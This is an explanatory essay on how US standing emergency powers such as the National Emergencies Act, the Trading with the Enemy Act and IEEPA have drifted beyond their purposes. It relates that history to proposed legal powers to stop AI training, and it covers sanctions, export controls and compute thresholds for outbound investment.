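# How standing emergency powers outgrow their purpose, and what that predicts for legal powers to stop AI training

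## What standing emergency powers are and how they drift

A standing emergency power is a legal power that stays on the statute book between crises and that a president or minister can activate by finding that an emergency exists. Legislatures define in advance what the government may do under such a power because a crisis may arrive faster than they can pass a law.

In the United States, many of these powers lie dormant until the president formally declares a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) distinguishes these standby laws from laws that are always available, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950 on military manufacturing, and from laws that expire automatically. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, for example, let the president impose certain wage and price controls for about three years and expired in 1974. An always-available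 law still counts as a standing emergency power if the executive can activate it by making its own finding, for instance that some import threatens national security. A Senate committee counted some 470 emergency provisions in 1973. A 2026 article on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, puts the current number at roughly 150, though the two counts may be based on different definitions.

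The subject now matters for artificial intelligence because legislatures were considering bills in late 2026 to create stop powers, meaning legal authority to order a company to suspend or stop training, deploying or operating an AI system. The US government had already used an older security law in June 2026 to take two AI models offline.

### Function creep and five measures of drift

Function creep is the use of a legal power for purposes, targets or instruments beyond those for which the legislature enacted it. The term is common in writing on technology and data. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it for data-processing systems as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in a system's proper activity. "Transformative" fits law well, because extensions that each look like a little more of the same add up to a different kind of power. "Imperceptibly"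 fits less well, because presidents publish their proclamations and much of the expansion is public.

Drift is a looser term that covers any movement away from what the legislature provided for. Five measures make it possible to compare powers.

| Measure | What to ask | What drift looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What counts as a crisis? | A sudden event at first, later a condition that has lasted for years |
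| Target | Whom does the power reach? | An enemy state at first, later a friendly state, a company or one person |
| Instrument | What does the government do? | A freeze on property at first, later a tax or a ban |
| Duration | How long does it go on? | Months at first, later decades of renewals |
| Purpose | What is it for? | Meeting the threat at first, later raising money or winning a concession |

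Edward Corwin, a constitutional scholar whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, described emergency conditions as ones lacking "enough of stability or recurrency" for the government to deal with them by rule. His description gives a rough test for the trigger and duration of an emergency power. If a president has renewed an emergency declaration every year for twenty years, the underlying condition is stable, and the legislature has had time to write a rule for it.

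A common sign of drift in the instrument is that the executive could have used a narrower law but did not. The narrower law usually has limits that the executive avoids by using emergency powers. The Notice & Comment article therefore proposes "authority-matching", under which courts should presume that a broad emergency statute does not authorise an action that a specific statute would ordinarily govern.

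Purpose is the hardest of the five to measure. Officials rarely announce that they have changed it, so the evidence must come from indirect signs, such as what a government accepts in return for lifting a measure.

A power's instrument, target and purpose can also change separately. In 1970, President Nixon relied on emergency provisions in the Feed and Forage Act, a Civil War-era law, to pay for operations in Cambodia (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026, *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*). The instrument, money for soldiers in the field, had hardly changed in a century, but the target and purpose had.

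### Broad drafting and knowing approval

Some powers that seem to have drifted were written broadly from the start. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA), which governs how a president declares, renews and ends a national emergency, does not define "national emergency". A president who declares one over a slow and familiar problem may be acting unwisely or on a pretext, but he has not stretched the Act's trigger, because Congress did not limit what counts as an emergency. By contrast, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source wholly or in substantial part abroad, so one can at least argue about whether a given use goes beyond the text. Any claim of drift therefore needs a baseline drawn from the words of the statute, what its sponsors told their colleagues, and its earliest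 uses. The boundary between broad drafting and drift is blurry in practice, since loose wording also makes later drift easy. But legislators can see loose wording in a bill before they vote, unlike the later uses.

A legislature may also knowingly approve a wider use. In the spring of 1861, with Congress out of session, President Lincoln blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the regular army by 22,714 men and the navy by 18,000, and called for 42,032 volunteers on three-year terms. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. When Congress met in July, Lincoln told members he had trusted them to ratify what he had done, and they passed legislation ratifying his actions on the armed forces. One may think Lincoln had overstepped and still not call the result function creep, because the legislature knew what it was approving and voted for it. A legislature's silence is much weaker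 evidence of approval. Years of funding for a programme that nobody debated fall between a vote and silence, and those cases call for judgement.

### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

Before 1976 a single proclamation could activate every standby statute at once. President Wilson issued the first of these in February 1917, over shipping, and Congress ended it by statute in 1921. Later ones lingered, and a Senate inquiry in the 1970s found four still in force. The U.S. Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976) cut off the powers that rested on those old declarations, after a delay of two years, and laid down a procedure for new ones. As amended, it runs like this:

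1. The president declares a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Nobody else has to agree.
2. The president names the statutes he means to use. Until he does, he may not use any emergency power. He can name them in the declaration or in later executive orders, so the list can grow while the emergency lasts.
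3. The president and the agencies keep a file of their orders and rules and send them to Congress. The president also reports what the emergency has cost in each six-month period.
4. Within six months, and in every six months after that, each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency.
5. On each anniversary the emergency lapses, unless in the ninety days before it the president has published a notice that it continues and has sent that notice to Congress.
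6. The emergency ends sooner if the president proclaims its end or if Congress enacts a joint resolution of termination. Pending proceedings still go on, and penalties that people have already incurred still stand.

Members of Congress promoted the six-monthly review, which Representative Romano Mazzoli described to the House in 1975 as "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with national emergencies. The review has rarely taken place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee carried it out for two consecutive periods around 1980, over the emergency concerning Iran. Its chairman, Frank Church, had also chaired the Senate inquiry, which may explain the committee's diligence. The Service found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting after that to discuss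 ending an emergency until a member introduced a resolution in 2005. In practice, both houses have treated "shall meet to consider a vote" as an option to vote every six months.

Presidents have followed the annual renewal requirement more consistently, but it has been no better at limiting their emergency powers. In *Beacon Products Corp. v. Reagan* (1987), a federal appeals court observed that continuing an emergency has the same formal requirements as declaring one. The president must issue a notice, send it to Congress and publish it. Without that notice the emergency would end, so the annual deadline is a kind of sunset, a date on which a power or order expires unless someone renews it, but the president who wants to keep the power is also the one who renews it.

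Congress gave itself a fast track for ending emergencies under the National Emergencies Act. A committee has fifteen calendar days to report a resolution and the full chamber then has three to vote, after which the other chamber follows the same timetable. If both meet their deadlines and agree on a text, the committee and floor stages take at most 36 days. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act has no explicit mechanism for enforcing these deadlines, and each house may change its own rules. In June 2021 the House majority turned off the fast track for a resolution by Representative Paul Gosar to end the COVID-19 emergency. Two days later Gosar introduced an identical text under a new number, and the majority then turned off the fast track for every resolution to end that emergency.

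### How *INS v. Chadha* raised the price of ending an emergency

The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both houses by simple majority and does not go to the president. A president who wanted to keep his emergency powers therefore could not veto it. This was a form of legislative veto, in which Congress delegates a power but reserves the right, for itself or one of its houses, to cancel the executive's use of that power.

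The Court case that ended it was about a deportation, not an emergency. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The immigration statute allowed either house of Congress to overrule such a decision. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others, without a debate, a recorded vote or printed copies of the resolution for members. Neither the Senate nor the president considered the resolution.

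In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House had acted unconstitutionally by passing a resolution that forced Chadha to leave the country. The Court reasoned that an act is legislative if it changes the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, and the resolution did so because Chadha could have stayed without it. Apart from a few explicit exceptions in the Constitution, legislative acts must pass both houses and then go to the president for signature or veto. Congress must therefore abide by its delegation of power until it changes the law through that process.

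The resolution against Chadha had neither passed both houses nor gone to the president. A concurrent resolution under the NEA would have passed both houses but not gone to the president, which was enough to make it invalid under the Court's reasoning. The NEA was not before the Court, which did not rule on it, but justices recognized that the reasoning extended beyond the case. Justice Powell, who would have decided the case on narrower grounds, wrote that the decision "apparently will invalidate every use of the legislative veto". Justice White attached to his dissent a list of 55 statutes with legislative veto provisions, including the NEA and IEEPA.

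Congress repaired the NEA in 1985 by replacing "concurrent resolution" with "joint resolution", according to an editorial note in the US Code. The president can veto a joint resolution. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, argued that little would be lost, because if majorities in both houses wanted to end an emergency and the president did not, they would reach the same impasse with either kind of resolution. That was a fair description of 1985, when a concurrent resolution was no longer binding. But under the 1976 law there would have been no impasse, because a concurrent resolution would have ended the emergency even if the president objected.

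Under the law's original text, 218 of 435 representatives and 51 of 100 senators could end an emergency, assuming every seat was filled and every member voted. Now the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. The president therefore needs only 34 senators to keep an emergency in force, even if every other member of Congress votes to end it. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 termination resolutions, and one had become law.

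The imbalance extends well beyond the NEA. *Delegation Running Ratchet*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that a bare majority of Congress can give a power to a president, who will gladly sign the bill, but Congress will probably need a supermajority to take it back. Justice Gorsuch called this a "one-way ratchet" in November 2025, when the Supreme Court heard argument over tariffs that President Trump had based on IEEPA. Justice Barrett took up the same concern, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). In his February 2026 opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Gorsuch wrote that once the Court reads a doubtful statute as granting a power, Congress may find it almost impossible to take that power back.

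Dreeben and colleagues think this is too gloomy. Congress also controls money, confirmations and oversight, and it has used these powers against presidents who resisted. In 2011, for example, President Obama objected to limits on transfers of detainees from Guantánamo Bay but signed them because Congress had put them in a spending bill he needed. Congress has also repealed old authorisations for war in Iraq, and President Biden signed the 2023 resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency.

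The Guantánamo case is the strongest of these. Biden had already announced an end date for his emergency, so he gave up only about a month of it. Withholding money also works best against powers that cost money to use, and an order forbidding a private company to do something costs the Treasury very little. Congress could still bar officials from spending their budgets on enforcing such an order, but only by putting the ban in a bill that the president wants enough to sign anyway.

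*Chadha* left Congress one other check. The Supreme Court said expressly that Congress may put time limits on the authority it grants, and cited a 1787 remark by James Madison in a footnote. Madison expected legislatures to limit the duration of laws, so that they would need "renewal instead of repeal", because repeals would be hard to pass over a president's objection. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has asked Congress to apply this idea to the NEA, so that an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The president would then need a majority in each house to continue the emergency, and either house could end it by doing nothing.

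## The Trading with the Enemy Act, from enemy property to peacetime economic control

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The Act banned trade with the enemy and created an Alien Property Custodian to hold enemy property. According to the law review article *Sanctions and the Emergency Constitution*, Congress was partly putting into statute rules that courts had already developed in cases on captured ships and wartime trade. Over the next sixty years, presidents used section 5(b) of the Act to close banks, restrict consumer credit, limit American investment abroad and maintain an embargo on Cuba. Casey (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, describes IEEPA as a branch of TWEA.

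### The 1917 text and the 1933 bank holiday

As enacted, section 5(b) let the president regulate foreign exchange, the export or hoarding of gold and silver, and transfers of credit between the United States and foreign countries. It exempted transactions wholly within the United States and did not mention peacetime emergencies. The fullest account of its later history is the House Committee on International Relations' *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1977), which draws largely on a Justice Department memorandum. The committee regarded the original section as a wartime power, although Congress had not limited it to World War I or given it an end date.

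After the war, President Wilson asked Congress to repeal his emergency statutes. In March 1921 Congress resolved that certain wartime laws should operate as though the war had ended, but it expressly excluded TWEA, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Trading with the enemy Act* (2009). The Custodian still held a large amount of property. The exclusion covered the whole Act, so section 5(b) survived along with the provisions on enemy property.

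On 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt cited section 5(b) to declare a national emergency and close the banks, to stop people from hoarding gold. The text gave him little support, because the country was not at war and the section still exempted domestic transactions. Congress met on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Act the same day. The new law extended section 5(b) to "any other period of national emergency declared by the President" and removed the domestic exemption. It also approved everything the president had done under the section since 4 March or would do later (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Emergency Powers*).

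Roosevelt signed the bill eight hours after it was introduced. No committee reported on it, members had no printed copies, and the House debated it for 38 minutes. Congress ratified the resulting banking regulations again in the Gold Reserve Act of 1934. The orders governing banks' payments of gold coin, bullion and gold certificates lasted until President Ford revoked them on 31 December 1974, according to notes in *Title 12* of the U.S. Code.

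### Wartime freezes and consumer credit

In April 1940 Roosevelt began issuing orders that froze the American assets of countries under Axis occupation, so that the occupiers could not force the owners to withdraw them. Congress ratified the first of these orders on 7 May. He issued more over the following year and eventually froze the assets of the Axis powers themselves.

In August 1941 he stretched the Act much further, ordering the Federal Reserve Board to control consumer credit in order to fight inflation. Section 5(b) covered transactions involving "banking institutions", and the administration decided that a shop selling durable goods on credit was one. Congress ratified this order too, in the First War Powers Act of 1941, though the House Committee on International Relations later wrote that the order appeared to go beyond section 5(b).

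That Act also gave section 5(b) its broadest wording. It let the president regulate or prohibit the import, export, use or transfer of any property in which a foreign country or national had an interest, and take ownership of that property. According to the committee reports on the 1941 amendment, which Justice Jackson cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Congress mainly wanted to strengthen the system for freezing foreign property. But the wording was much broader, covering friendly countries as well as enemies and trade as well as frozen accounts.

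### How the Korean emergency outlived the war

President Truman declared a national emergency on 16 December 1950, during the Korean War. His proclamation warned of "world conquest by communist imperialism". No president ended the emergency after the fighting stopped. Section 5(b) required only that some declared emergency be in force, so the president's measures did not have to be connected to it.

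By 1977 four programmes under section 5(b) depended on Truman's declaration:

- an embargo on North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia, and a freeze on older Chinese assets that had outlasted the trade embargo on China;
- an embargo on Cuba;
- a ban on Americans, including the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, buying strategic goods abroad for delivery to communist countries;
- a freeze on assets of East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia.

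The last of these freezes dated from the Second World War, so the Korean emergency was keeping in force a measure older than the Korean War.

Congress had passed the Export Administration Act, which governed export controls, for limited periods so that it would have to review the law before renewing it. When the Act lapsed, as it did several times between 1972 and 1976, presidents also used the 1950 emergency to keep its regulations in force under section 5(b).

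On 1 January 1968, President Johnson limited direct investment abroad by American companies to reduce the gap between the money leaving the country and the money coming in. This was a new use of section 5(b), and he cited the emergency Truman had declared seventeen years earlier. The House Committee on International Relations lists the ratifications of 1933, 1940 and 1941 but mentions no later vote ratifying Johnson's controls. Legislation ended the controls in 1974.

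### Nixon's import surcharge of 1971

On 15 August 1971 President Nixon declared another national emergency, again over the balance of payments, and imposed a 10% surcharge on imports. His proclamation partly suspended earlier proclamations that had lowered tariffs under trade agreements, then added the surcharge, capping the total duty on each product at the higher rate already in the tariff schedule. Nixon ended the surcharge in December. Chief Justice Roberts noted in *Learning Resources* that it lasted less than five months and that, after exceptions, the effective rate was 4.8%.

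The proclamation cited the Tariff Act of 1930 and the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, but not TWEA. Government lawyers turned to section 5(b) only after an importer, Yoshida International, challenged the surcharge in court. They argued that TWEA's power to "regulate" importation authorised the surcharge even if the two trade laws did not. The trial court disagreed, but an appeals court accepted the argument in 1975.

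Roberts called this reliance on TWEA a "*post hoc* defense". Justice Kagan added that in the three decades after 1941, six presidents used the power to regulate imports but never to impose tariffs. Roosevelt had at least named section 5(b) when he closed the banks, and Congress voted on his action within days, whereas in 1971 the president did not claim the power when he acted, and the approval came from a court. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress created a separate and much narrower power for such surcharges, capped at 15% and limited to 150 days.

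### The Church and Mathias inquiry

The Vietnam War, and especially the incursion into Cambodia, led senators to ask what other powers presidents had accumulated. In 1972 the Senate created a special committee, co-chaired by the Democrat Frank Church and the Republican Charles Mathias, to study how to end the Korean emergency, the only one the senators knew about. The staff soon found three more still in force: Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and Nixon's emergencies of March 1970, over a postal strike, and August 1971.

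Nobody in either branch had a complete list of the statutes that these declarations activated. The staff searched the Air Force's computer tapes of the US Code for words such as "invasion" and "national emergency". Two teams checked several thousand results against the original statutes and counted 470 provisions. The attorney general had listed 99 such grants of power in 1939, though he probably counted differently.

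In the *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), staff of the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency blamed Congress, writing that a charge of executive usurpation could not be sustained because Congress had handed over its legislative power through ordinary lawmaking. The executive drafted the bills during a crisis, and Congress passed them with little review and usually no provision for ending the powers. The staff traced this habit to 1933, when Roosevelt used the nearest available statute, whatever its original purpose, and counted on Congress to agree afterwards.

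In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) urged Congress to put an end date on every future grant of emergency power. The August 1974 version of the committee's own bill, the National Emergencies Act, would have ended emergencies automatically. That October, Mathias offered amendments, agreed with the administration, that replaced automatic termination with six-monthly reviews, which Congress has since mostly ignored. The House later restored a weaker form of expiry, an annual renewal deadline.

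The Act also exempted section 5(b) and several other statutes until committees could study them. According to the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers, many departments had come to depend on the exempted laws for their daily work during decades of emergency rule, and ending those laws abruptly would have disrupted that work.

### Was it drift if Congress approved?

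In 1977, after studying section 5(b), the House Committee on International Relations concluded that the section had become "essentially an unlimited grant of authority" through "usage and amendment". The committee held presidents more responsible than the Senate committee had, writing that successive presidents had "seized upon the open-endedness" of the section and turned it into something quite different from what Congress had envisioned in 1917.

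The best argument against calling this drift is that Congress approved the most important step. The law of 9 March 1933 extended section 5(b) from war to peacetime, so using it in peacetime after that date no longer stretched the text. Members had barely seen the bill and may not have understood it well, but they knew the president wanted the power to deal with a banking crisis. Congress also ratified the early freezes and the credit controls, so those did not stretch the text either.

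That defence gets much weaker after 1950. The House committee read the 1933 debate as showing that members thought such powers should not normally be available in peacetime. Yet the text they passed did not limit how long an emergency could last or what the president could do with it, and Truman's emergency stayed in force for more than 25 years. The Cuba embargo at least fitted his warning about communism, and the 1941 wording clearly allowed it, so broad drafting explains much of that case. Johnson's controls are harder to classify. Restricting flows of money abroad was close to what Congress had authorised in 1917, but the emergency he relied on was about something else. The surcharge is the clearest case of drift, because the government used a power over foreign property to justify a tax, and Congress had never voted to endorse that use.

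By ratifying earlier uses, Congress may also have encouraged later ones. Harold Maier, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told the House subcommittee that Congress had turned section 5(b) into a general grant of lawmaking power by repeatedly approving broad readings of it, explicitly or implicitly. If he was right, the votes that made the early steps legitimate also gave presidents reason to act first and expect approval later.

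### What Congress changed in 1977

Congress responded with *Public Law 95-223*, which President Carter signed on 28 December 1977. It deleted the 1933 words on peacetime emergencies from section 5(b), limiting TWEA to wartime again. The House committee specified in its report that "wartime" meant wars declared by Congress. The law created IEEPA for other emergencies.

IEEPA lets the president use its powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad that is named in the declaration, and a new threat needs a new declaration. A president could no longer rely on an old emergency to deal with a new problem, as Johnson had done with the Korean emergency. The law also left out the power to take ownership of foreign property and the power over purely domestic transactions. It protected personal communications and most humanitarian donations, and it required presidents to consult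 Congress where possible and report every six months.

IEEPA kept much of the old power. Its wording on foreign property was almost unchanged from 1941 and still included the power to "regulate" importation. The House committee considered but rejected a fixed time limit on emergencies because it wanted presidents to have enough flexibility for unforeseen events. The House bill would have let Congress veto individual regulations, but the final law contains no such provision.

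Congress also left the existing embargoes and asset freezes under TWEA. If the government was using section 5(b) against a country on 1 July 1977, the president could keep using it by finding each year that this was in the national interest. This preserved the Cuba embargo without requiring a new emergency. The House committee acknowledged that it exempted these programmes because few if any responded to an existing emergency, and applying IEEPA's test would in effect have ended them. Members thought that arguing over Cuba and Vietnam would make the reform too divisive.

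The committee wanted future emergencies to be "rare and brief". Yet it also explained that if the Export Administration Act lapsed again, a president could declare a national emergency because of the lapse and use IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force.

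## IEEPA sanctions, from Iran in 1979 to individuals, courts and technology

President Carter declared the first emergency under IEEPA on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran, and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency is still in force. On 3 November 2026 President Trump extended it into its forty-eighth year because, according to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), relations "have not yet normalized" and work on the January 1981 agreements is still going on. Presidents have since used IEEPA against drug traffickers, hackers, international prosecutors and suppliers of equipment for the power grid.

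### How a sanction works

The president first finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad and declares a national emergency over it. An executive order, usually the same document that declares the emergency, then sets out what is forbidden and what sort of person the ban covers. IEEPA lists nine verbs for what the president may do with foreign property, from "investigate" to "prohibit", as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Learning Resources*. One of them, which Congress added in 2001, lets the president block property during an investigation, before the government has finished collecting its evidence.

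Many orders describe a category, such as people who carry out serious cyberattacks from abroad, instead of naming anyone. The Treasury decides who belongs in it, normally after consulting the State Department, and its Office of Foreign Assets Control adds their names to its public list of "specially designated nationals". No judge approves a listing beforehand, and the person often learns of it from the announcement. American banks must immediately freeze whatever they hold for that person. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell, spend or move the property without a licence. The freeze also covers any company in which listed persons together own half or more, even if the company itself is not listed.

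Sanctions also affect third parties. Americans may not do business with a listed person without a licence, and a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison. The ban often does not cover foreigners abroad, but many orders let the Treasury list anyone who gives a listed person material support. A bank in Frankfurt or Dubai that keeps such a customer therefore risks being listed itself and losing access to dollars. Banks tend to be cautious and close accounts they could legally have kept.

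A listed person can ask the Treasury to reconsider or can sue, though judges defer heavily to the government on national security. The emergency declaration itself is even harder to challenge. Diamond (2026) notes in *One Emergency After Another* that courts often treat such challenges as political questions, which they leave to the other branches. Whether IEEPA's main condition, a national emergency, is met therefore depends mostly on the president's judgement.

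### How the targets changed

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every declaration up to 24 June 2026. These orders mark the main changes of target:

| Date of order | Target | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 1979 | The government of Iran | In force |
| 1 May 1985 | Trade with Nicaragua | Ended March 1990 |
| 21 October 1995 | Significant drug traffickers | In force |
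| 23 September 2001 | People who commit or support terrorism | In force |
| 1 April 2015 | People behind major cyberattacks | In force |
| 20 December 2017 | Human-rights abusers and corrupt officials anywhere | In force |
| 15 May 2019 | Foreign suppliers of information technology | In force |
| 11 June 2020 | People connected with the International Criminal Court | Ended April 2021 |
| 6 February 2025 | The International Criminal Court again | In force |

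President Clinton had already declared emergencies over private groups before he used IEEPA against drug traffickers. In September 1993, two years before he acted against the traffickers, he used it against UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola. In January 1995 he used it against terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process.

The Act's wording already covered individuals as well as states, since its power over property in which any foreign national has an interest applies to a trafficker's bank account as plainly as to a central bank's reserves. Sanctions for corruption and human-rights abuse fit less easily with the Act's requirement of an unusual threat, because these abuses are always happening somewhere in the world, unlike a sudden event such as an embassy seizure.

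The 2019 order also changed the kind of restriction. It let the Commerce Department block American companies from buying or using technology from suppliers under the control of a "foreign adversary", rather than freezing anyone's assets, so it most directly restrained American buyers.

The orders against the International Criminal Court went furthest in whom they targeted. The court tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, and most of America's allies belong to it, though the United States does not. In 2020 its prosecutor was investigating possible crimes in Afghanistan, including by American personnel, and the Treasury put her on the same sanctions list as terrorists and traffickers. President Biden ended the emergency behind these sanctions in April 2021. President Trump declared a new one in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the prime minister of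 Israel, and this time the order itself named the prosecutor.

These sanctions also put Americans at risk of punishment for giving legal advice. Four law professors and a legal charity sued over the 2020 order because their help to the prosecutor could count as a forbidden service. In January 2021 a federal judge in New York stopped the government from enforcing the order against them, on free-speech grounds.

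A newer order on technology, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), of 26 August, concerns foreign equipment in the high-voltage electricity grid. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order 14421*, a law-firm summary, the order also reaches software, digital services and remote access connected with that equipment. It covers suppliers from countries under a US arms embargo, and the energy secretary may add any other country whose conduct he finds "detrimental to the national security or foreign policy of the United States". The order's ban applies only if the secretary also finds that the equipment poses an undue risk, so much of its effect depends on how the department uses it.

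### How many emergencies, and how long they last

Casey counted 77 emergencies declared under IEEPA by 1 September 2025, of which 46 were still in force. In January 2024, 69 had been declared and 39 were in force. The Brennan Center's list adds two from January 2026, over Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba, and the August 2026 order on the electricity grid brings the total declared to at least 80. Casey says an IEEPA emergency often lasts nearly a decade.

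That figure covers emergencies of very different lengths. Several early ones ended fairly soon after the government they targeted fell or changed course. The one over Panama lasted two years, Haiti three, Nicaragua just under five and South Africa just under six. Others have gone on much longer, and the one over Zimbabwe lasted 21 years. The emergencies over drug trafficking, terrorism, cyberattacks and human-rights abuse have never ended. Nobody expects a year without these problems, so there is never an obvious time to stop renewing the emergencies over them. When presidents did end an emergency over a problem rather than a government, they usually merged it into another. The 1990 emergency over chemical and biological weapons, for instance, became part of a wider one in 1994 that is still in force.

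An emergency can also outlast its original purpose. In May 2003 President Bush declared an emergency to shield Iraq's reconstruction fund from legal claims. President Obama ended that protection in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026.

Presidents have occasionally missed the annual deadline for renewing an emergency. President Obama renewed a second Iran emergency, dating from 1995, two months early in January 2017. It was not renewed again until March 2018, so the Brennan Center treats it as having technically lapsed in between. President Trump's first grid emergency, declared in May 2020, also seems to have lapsed. President Biden suspended the order for 90 days in January 2021, and the Center found no sign that anyone later renewed or formally ended the emergency. The deadline can therefore end an emergency power that no president wants to keep.

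### The case for IEEPA sanctions

Much of this history is defensible. If the alternative is an embargo, the shift towards sanctioning individuals has probably spared many bystanders. The 1985 order cut off trade with all of Nicaragua, including farmers and shopkeepers who had no say in the Sandinista government's actions, whereas the 2017 order lets the Treasury freeze a corrupt minister's accounts while his country goes on trading. The advantage shrinks when the listed "person" is a central bank or a national oil company, because a whole population may depend on its payments.

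The other defence is that Congress has gone along with most of it. Casey reports that until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency and had repeatedly passed laws directing presidents to use the Act to impose sanctions. Some of these laws waive the requirement to declare an emergency. Some scholars therefore see IEEPA as a quick way to carry out what Congress wants, while others see it as another source of unchecked power, much like TWEA.

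The sanctions on South Africa support the first view. President Reagan imposed limited sanctions under IEEPA in September 1985. A year later Congress took over the policy by passing a stronger law over his veto. The law set conditions for lifting sanctions, such as the release of political prisoners. In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush found that South Africa had met the conditions and ended both the statutory sanctions and the emergency.

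The human-rights sanctions are a more mixed case, because Congress voted for the policy but the president went beyond what it had passed. The Global Magnitsky Act of 2016 authorised sanctions for "gross violations" of human rights, mainly those against people who exposed official wrongdoing or defended rights. The 2017 order implementing the act also used IEEPA, and covered any "serious human rights abuse".

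So Congress has approved a large part of the sanctions system, and not all of it is function creep. But Congress has done much less to check whether each emergency is still an emergency. Diamond writes that IEEPA has become a "standard tool of foreign policy", often used for emergencies of doubtful legitimacy. He finds that presidents before Trump's second term mostly kept their other emergency powers for real crises. One plausible reason for the difference is that sanctions under IEEPA hurt foreigners first, and foreigners do not vote. When Trump used the Act to impose tariffs in 2025, American importers paid them, and the courts stopped the tariffs.

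### The Berman amendment and the TikTok ban

One exclusion in IEEPA has remained effective. The Berman amendment of 1988, named after Representative Howard Berman, barred the president from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as books, films and photographs. The Treasury read the exclusion narrowly and did not apply it to material without a physical form, among other things. In response, Congress extended it in 1994 to information in any format or medium.

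The main test came on 6 August 2020, when President Trump issued orders against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and WeChat, the messaging app owned by Tencent. He relied on the 2019 emergency about technology suppliers instead of declaring a new one. The Commerce Department then prepared to bar American app stores from offering the apps and other companies from providing the services that kept them running.

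TikTok sued, and so did three people who made a living from their videos on it. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions that only happened to involve information. Judges in Washington and Philadelphia rejected that argument between September and December 2020. They reasoned that TikTok's users were exchanging films, photographs and art across borders, and that cutting off the companies that carried this material would at least indirectly prohibit the exchange. Because the exclusion also covered indirect prohibitions, the government could not avoid it by regulating only the business transactions.

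A judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat order in September 2020 because it raised serious questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Berman amendment was therefore the basis for stopping the TikTok ban but not the WeChat one.

These were preliminary rulings, and no appeals court had decided the Berman question when President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021. Even so, the exclusion pushed the dispute back to Congress. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Unlike the 2020 orders, the law needed a vote in Congress.

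The same exclusion may limit what a president can do to AI systems under IEEPA. In June 2026 the government used export-control law to issue an order against two models made by the American company Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the order, partly because a model and its answers are arguably informational materials. A company that sued over the order has made the same argument. The exclusion is harder to apply to a model than to TikTok, because a model can carry out tasks as well as supply text.

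### Cloud computing, investment and AI training

In April 2015 President Obama declared an emergency under IEEPA over cyberattacks so that he could freeze foreign hackers' assets. Within nine years that emergency had become a basis for planned reports on AI training. In January 2021 President Trump used it to call for rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check the identity of their foreign customers. In October 2023 President Biden used it again in an executive order on AI. He told the Commerce Department to propose that cloud companies report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had made the reporting rule final. Each step had some logic to it, since hackers rent servers and a capable model might help them.

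Controls on investment went further and did take effect. On 9 August 2023 President Biden declared an emergency over American investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", which meant China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury's outbound investment rule has applied since 2 January 2025 and covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. For AI it looks partly at what a system is for, such as military use or mass surveillance, and partly at a training compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the system:

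- above 10^23 operations, an American investor must notify the Treasury of the deal;
- above 10^24 operations, the rule forbids the deal if the training data consists mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA;
- above 10^25 operations, the rule forbids the deal whatever the data.

Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, so the notification threshold was already low when the rule began. The rule restricts Americans' funding of AI training, but it does not stop anyone from training a model. President Johnson had used TWEA to limit American investment abroad in 1968, and 55 years later IEEPA served a similar purpose for a very different reason.

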